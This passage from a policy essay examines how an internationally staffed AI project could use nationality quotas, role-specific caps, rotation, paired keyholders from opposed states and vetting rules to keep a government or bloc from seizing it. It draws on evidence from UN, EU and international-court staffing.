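Article 100 of the United Nations Charter forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. Article 101 says that hiring should depend above all on efficiency, competence and integrity, with "due regard" to recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible. The two articles are in some tension, because staff members' nationality would matter much less if they really took no instructions. According to the United Nations' *Assessment of the system of desirable ranges* (2018), the General Assembly wanted a mix of nationalities in a 1947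 resolution to avoid the "undue predominance of national practices"; the system was not designed to stop a group of states from seizing control.

Since 1988 a formula has given each member a "desirable range" of posts. It divides 40 per cent of the posts equally among the members, 55 per cent in proportion to what they pay into the regular budget, and 5 per cent by population. A member's three shares add up to the midpoint of its range, which extends 15 per cent either side, or further for small countries.

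For example, the United States' equal share of the 5,100 posts is 10.6. Its 22 per cent budget assessment adds 617.1 and its population adds about 10.8, so the midpoint is 638.5 and the range is 543 to 734. *Composition of the Secretariat* (February 2025), a United Nations advisory committee report, gives the same range, so the old weights evidently still apply. In late 2024 the United States had only 435 people in these posts. China had 152, and its minimum was 413. Italy had 161, and its maximum was 117. The ranges are targets, and there is no penalty for missing them.

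The formula does not limit blocs. The nine founders in MacAskill's design owed about half of the regular budget in 2024, which would give them a combined midpoint of roughly 30 per cent of posts. Each could stay within its own range while acting with the others.

The ranges also leave out most of the staff. Since January 2024 they have covered professional and senior posts funded by the regular budget, including those in peacekeeping and political missions, but not language posts. At the end of that year there were 5,127 such posts in a Secretariat of 35,231 people, according to the Secretary-General's report, the United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (October 2025). Of those posts, 906 were vacant and another 256 were held by people who did not count towards any country's total. The ranges also exclude posts that governments fund voluntarily, so a rich member can pay for extra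 jobs without affecting the count.

The UN's system for distributing posts by nationality counts a junior economist as much as a director. Secretaries-General put forward options for weighting posts by salary in 2005 and 2010, but the General Assembly did not adopt them. An AI project that copied the UN formula could satisfy it without giving anyone from outside the bloc a critical role.

### Who gets the senior jobs

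The General Assembly has a separate rule for senior posts. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*, nobody should normally succeed a compatriot in such a post, and no single country or bloc (a "group of States") should keep these posts to itself.

Powerful members have largely ignored it. The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) describes peacekeeping as historically a French post, political affairs as American and counter-terrorism as Russian. Britain has kept humanitarian affairs. A government would most want a sympathetic official in these departments, and an overall count of nationalities doesn't show which country holds which post.

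Americans held more than 30 per cent of roughly the 80 most senior posts in the UN Secretariat in its early years and a far smaller share by 1980, according to annual data on the nationalities of senior staff from 1947 to 2007. Citizens of other rich democracies, mostly American allies from the UN's early days, took the places they gave up. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together held 41 per cent of the senior posts in 1965 and 45 per cent in 2005, although their share of the world's population fell from 18 per cent to 13. Over those forty years, a cap on Americans would have appeared to work even though the share that a bloc cap would limit had not fallen.

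The same figures are a reason not to treat the bloc as a unit. America's old allies voted with it less and less often in the General Assembly, especially from the 1980s, so a Swede or a Canadian was a poorer substitute for an American in a post than in 1950. Small countries also held many senior posts for their size. Sweden has about 0.1 per cent of the world's people and held 4.3 per cent of the posts. This may reflect a reputation for fairness or hard lobbying, since countries with more embassies also tended to get more of the jobs.

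At lower ranks, the staff of 35 UN bodies came to represent the world's population better between 1997 and 2015, though the need for competent people still influenced hiring.

Leaders still affect who joins their agencies. In 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, when a country's citizen was head or deputy head, the number of professional staff from that country grew about 4 per cent faster the following year. At that rate, a country with 100 people in the agency would gain about 20 more over five years. Clerical staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally, showed no such effect. Countries close to the leader's own also gained posts, even when they spoke a different language. These figures don't show whether the new recruits did anything for the governments concerned, but they suggest that a director who had used up the national quota might turn to allies next.

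### Whether officials favour their own country

Courts provide some of the clearest evidence about behaviour, because judges' votes are public. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005) found that judges at the International Court of Justice voted for their own country about 90 per cent of the time when it was a party to the case. The judges also tended to favour countries about as rich as their own. But they showed little or no sign of favouring military allies, which is mildly encouraging for a project made up of allied states. However, a lawsuit over a sea border is very different from the seizure of an AI project, and a judge from an allied country usually has nothing to gain from the lawsuit.

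Voeten (2008) studied patterns of dissent at the European Court of Human Rights. He found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own government, but none that judges in general voted along geopolitical lines. Judges from former communist countries were more likely than others to rule against their own governments, which is the opposite of what people assume when they set nationality quotas.

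The European Commission's members promise to be independent of the governments that nominate them. Gehring and Schneider (2018) studied the commissioners for agriculture, who controlled the largest part of the EU budget. A country's share of the whole budget rose by about one percentage point, or about 850 million euros a year, while its citizen held the job. But commissioners are politicians, not ordinary staff. The comparison also doesn't show whether commissioners follow instructions or simply know the farmers at home and sympathise with them.

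Staff may also serve a powerful member state other than their own. Clark and Dolan (2021) examined the reforms that the World Bank required from borrowers. Countries that voted with the United States at the UN had to make fewer reforms, and on less sensitive subjects. Clark and Dolan found no evidence that the US government had intervened for these countries. They suggest instead that the Bank's staff, perhaps without realising it, designed loans that the United States, its largest shareholder, would like. They inferred this from the loans, not from direct evidence of what staff were thinking, so some other difference between the borrowers might explain part of the result.

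If economists at an international organisation anticipate American wishes whatever their nationality, replacing an Indian or a Dane with a Brazilian would change little. An AI project with American data centres and a large American share of the votes could produce the same habit in its staff, who would learn which proposals succeed and stop making the others.

This evidence supports the modest conclusion that officials often favour their home country when it has a direct interest, and favour it more when their own future depends on that country. None of the evidence comes from a case in which staff had to decide whether to help their government seize something.

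### Who can reward or punish an employee

A government's hold on an employee depends on who pays their salary, who decides their next promotion, who can order them home, and who can hurt them or their family. An international organisation pays and promotes its own career staff. When a government seconds an employee, lending them to the organisation and usually taking them back afterwards, it often keeps all four powers.

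The Soviet Union used secondment almost exclusively. It lent its citizens to the UN for a few years, took back part of their UN salaries and chose their next jobs. In 1985 the US Senate's intelligence committee reported that 800 Soviet citizens held such posts and that they answered to Soviet missions. The committee wanted to make Soviet staff look sinister, but other evidence supports its account of the basic arrangement.

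Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on secondment to the UN, applied for asylum in the United States in February 1983 and asked the UN for a career post. His superiors thought well of his work, but the UN let his contract expire that December. It reasoned that the contract rested on a secondment and that he could not expect a renewal without Moscow's involvement. The UN's own tribunal accepted this. A seconded employee who refuses an order from home may lose the international job too.

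Even so, Soviet control was imperfect. Arkady Shevchenko, the highest-ranking Soviet citizen in the UN Secretariat, worked secretly for the CIA for more than two years before he defected in 1978. Anyone judging by nationality alone would have assumed he was loyal to Moscow.

A career contract gives staff less protection than it appears to. In the early 1950s a Senate subcommittee accused Americans at the UN of communism, and the Secretary-General dismissed several who refused to answer its questions, including permanent staff. The tribunal ruled for eleven of them, but they received compensation instead of getting their jobs back. In September 2018 the Chinese authorities detained Meng Hongwei, the president of Interpol, on a visit home. Interpol announced his resignation within two weeks, and a Chinese court later jailed him for bribery. Meng was also still a vice-minister in Beijing, so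 he was not a typical international official. But any employee with parents or property at home could face similar pressure.

Secondment looks quite different in the European Commission, a friendlier setting. The Commission borrows experts from national ministries, usually for up to four years, while the ministries keep paying their salaries. Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol (2008) surveyed and interviewed current and former secondees and found that they mostly acted as members of their department, as specialists or as Europeans, and that the European outlook largely faded once they went home. However, the secondees were describing their own behaviour, and any who had taken orders from a ministry would have had good reason not to mention it. They also worked on ordinary policy, on which the ministries may not have cared enough to give orders.

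So not every seconded employee is an agent of their government, but a project can't tell in advance which of them would obey it in a crisis. The project can still reduce their incentive to obey. It could offer keyholders a single long, non-renewable term, a pension that their government can't touch, and a right for their families to live abroad. The European Court of Human Rights made a similar change in 2010, when its judges' renewable six-year terms were replaced with single nine-year terms.

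### Two kinds of refusal

If staff are loyal to the project, an American keyholder may refuse an American order to seize it. If staff obey their governments, the American will comply, but a keyholder from a rival state will refuse because that state would lose from the seizure. Measures that make staff more independent of their governments make the American more likely to refuse, but they may weaken the protection that comes from balancing nationalities.

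| Situation | Keyholder loyal to the project | Keyholder who obeys the home government |
|---|---|---|
| The home government orders a seizure | Refuses | Helps |
| Other governments attempt a seizure that would hurt the home state | Refuses | Refuses |
| A bloc captures the project through a valid board vote | Probably complies | Refuses if the home state is a rival, complies if it is in the bloc |
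| The home government orders obstruction of legitimate work | Ignores the order | Obstructs |

Loyalty to the project works better in the first and last rows, and no worse in the second. It is weak against lawful capture, because a conscientious international official carries out the board's decisions, and a bloc with enough votes can determine those decisions. A keyholder who obeys a rival of the bloc would be useful in that case.

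Even moderate loyalty helps if a seizure needs several people. Suppose a bloc needs all five of its own keyholders, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses, which stops the seizure, is about 67 per cent. If the governments can replace each refuser once, with someone just as likely to refuse, each post has a 96 per cent chance of producing a willing keyholder, and the chance of stopping the seizure falls to 18 per cent. A government that can replace keyholders at will needs only to find compliant ones, however honest the first group was. These figures are invented, and a crisis that persuaded one keyholder might persuade all five.

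The project should therefore control the appointment and removal of keyholders from the largest bloc, and make them hard to remove. It has less reason to weaken a rival government's influence over its own keyholder. But treating the two groups of keyholders differently would be difficult to defend in a treaty, and the rival's keyholder would be the most likely to obstruct ordinary work.

### Caps, roles, rotation and pairs

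A national cap is useful against one government acting alone, because it limits how many loyal citizens that government can place and is easy to check. It may do nothing against a bloc, as the earlier count of independent parties showed. Judging by the UN's senior posts, it could even shift places from one ally to another. A project that put much political effort into national caps and then stopped there would gain too little for that effort.

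A cap on a whole bloc needs an agreed list of blocs. Formal alliances are the easiest test, though they miss countries that depend on the same protector without a treaty. Voting records in the UN General Assembly would identify some of these countries, but governments can change how they vote if it affects their quota. The project's members, including those in the bloc, would also have to negotiate regular revisions to the list. The UN reviews its own ranges every five years, and one of its committees has stressed that the next review should involve close consultation with member states.

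Quotas by role are probably more valuable than either kind of overall cap. The project would list its critical roles, such as approving changes to the model, controlling the keys, administering the machines and auditing the training code, and apply a separate limit to each. This would stop a bloc from holding every auditing job while meeting an overall cap by giving outsiders jobs in the press office. But power shifts between jobs. An engineer who maintains the software for approving changes may matter more than the official who approves them, and only somebody who understands the system would know. The list should therefore include deputies, contractors and anyone who can grant access to others.

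Rotation prevents a country from treating a post as its own, which was the purpose of the General Assembly's rule on senior jobs. It also gives each new holder a chance to discover what the previous one did. But if staff return to their ministries after two years, they will spend the second year thinking about their next job at home. Voeten's finding about insecure careers suggests that this is a real problem. Moving career staff between posts inside the project avoids it, but lets more people learn each secret.

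Pairing requires two keyholders from opposed states to act together. American nuclear missile crews already have two officers who must both turn their keys, but both are American, so the rule guards against a rogue officer and not against an order from Washington. A pair from opposed states guards against both. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on knowing whom staff obey. If both keyholders obey their governments, the one from the rival state will refuse to help with a seizure, and if both are loyal to the project, each will refuse independently. Pairing fails if one keyholder is loyal to the bloc and the other has been bribed, or if the two governments strike a deal.

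Pairs also have the drawbacks of any rival veto, including deadlock. Each keyholder would need a deputy from the same side, because otherwise an illness would stop work or, worse, give the bloc an excuse to appoint its own substitute for the day.

### Who gets through the vetting

Close allies could fill most of a quota that is formally open to every member, because most critical roles would require a security clearance. National governments do most of this vetting. NATO relies on each member to clear its own citizens, and the European Commission asks an employee's national authorities to investigate. The United States rarely gives foreigners access to its secrets, and then only within limits. It trusts its Five Eyes partners' vetting far more than it would trust vetting by a country without close ties to it.

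Belfield expects American agencies to do the vetting for an allied project. He notes that in 2024 none of the AI companies had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. At roughly that level, a developer could probably stop criminals and disloyal insiders. He adds that a company may need help from its own country's intelligence services at the top two levels. A project that accepted such help would be safer from thieves, but the agencies protecting it would also have a say in who could work there.

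Suppose 100 qualified people apply for critical roles, half from allied countries and half from elsewhere. If 80 per cent of the allied applicants get a clearance and 20 per cent of the others do, the project can choose from 40 allies and 10 outsiders. Allies then make up four-fifths of the eligible pool, even though the quota contains no rule about clearance. If the rules reserve 40 per cent of the posts for outsiders, the project must leave some posts empty, relax its standards or quietly reclassify some posts as non-critical.

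The UN has had a milder version of this problem. It reported that each vacancy in posts subject to the ranges attracted about 175 applications between 2020 and 2024, but only about one of these came from countries with nobody in those posts. A quota does not create candidates, and recruiting them from distant or hostile countries would take years of preparation. A project in a hurry would be tempted to hire whoever already had a clearance.

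Security clearances also give governments a way to control staff they no longer pay. If a permanent employee's home authorities withdraw their clearance, the employee may have to leave the job, which amounts to a recall. The project could reduce this danger by having a mixed panel decide on clearances, using evidence from national authorities. Governments would probably resist, since the evidence often comes from sources they don't want to reveal.

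A more practical answer is to give outsiders roles that let them block actions but expose few secrets. Someone who approves changes to the model, or holds part of a key, doesn't need to read the weights. The project could reserve these jobs for people from outside the largest bloc and accept more ordinary vetting for them. The job of auditing the training code is harder to give to outsiders, because nobody can check code for a hidden loyalty without seeing how it works.

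A nationality quota can miss some of a person's ties to other countries. The UN recognises only one nationality for each employee, even if the person has two passports, so a citizen of both Brazil and the United States could fill a Brazilian place while remaining subject to American law. Education may also connect an official to a country, so Kharitonova and Bunina (2025), of a Russian state research institute, used published biographies to check where senior UN staff had studied. A degree from an American university is weak evidence of loyalty to Washington, but if every keyholder had one, the project would be less diverse than its list of nationalities implied.

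Residence may matter most in an emergency. Ten keyholders from ten countries who all live near an American data centre are within reach of the same police force, which could also question their families or threaten their visas. If they live at home instead, each is within reach of a different government, and the host country can't detain them. Their own governments can pressure them more easily, but anyone who sets a nationality quota already assumes this.

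To deal with these ties, the project could record every citizenship, recent residence and close family connection, and count a person towards the cap of each bloc with strong influence over them. The Brazilian-American would take an American place and could not fill one reserved for outsiders. This would be intrusive and would exclude some of the best candidates, since many leading AI researchers were born in one country and built their careers in another. The project could apply the stricter count only to the few people who hold keys or can alter the model, and count everyone else under a single nationality.
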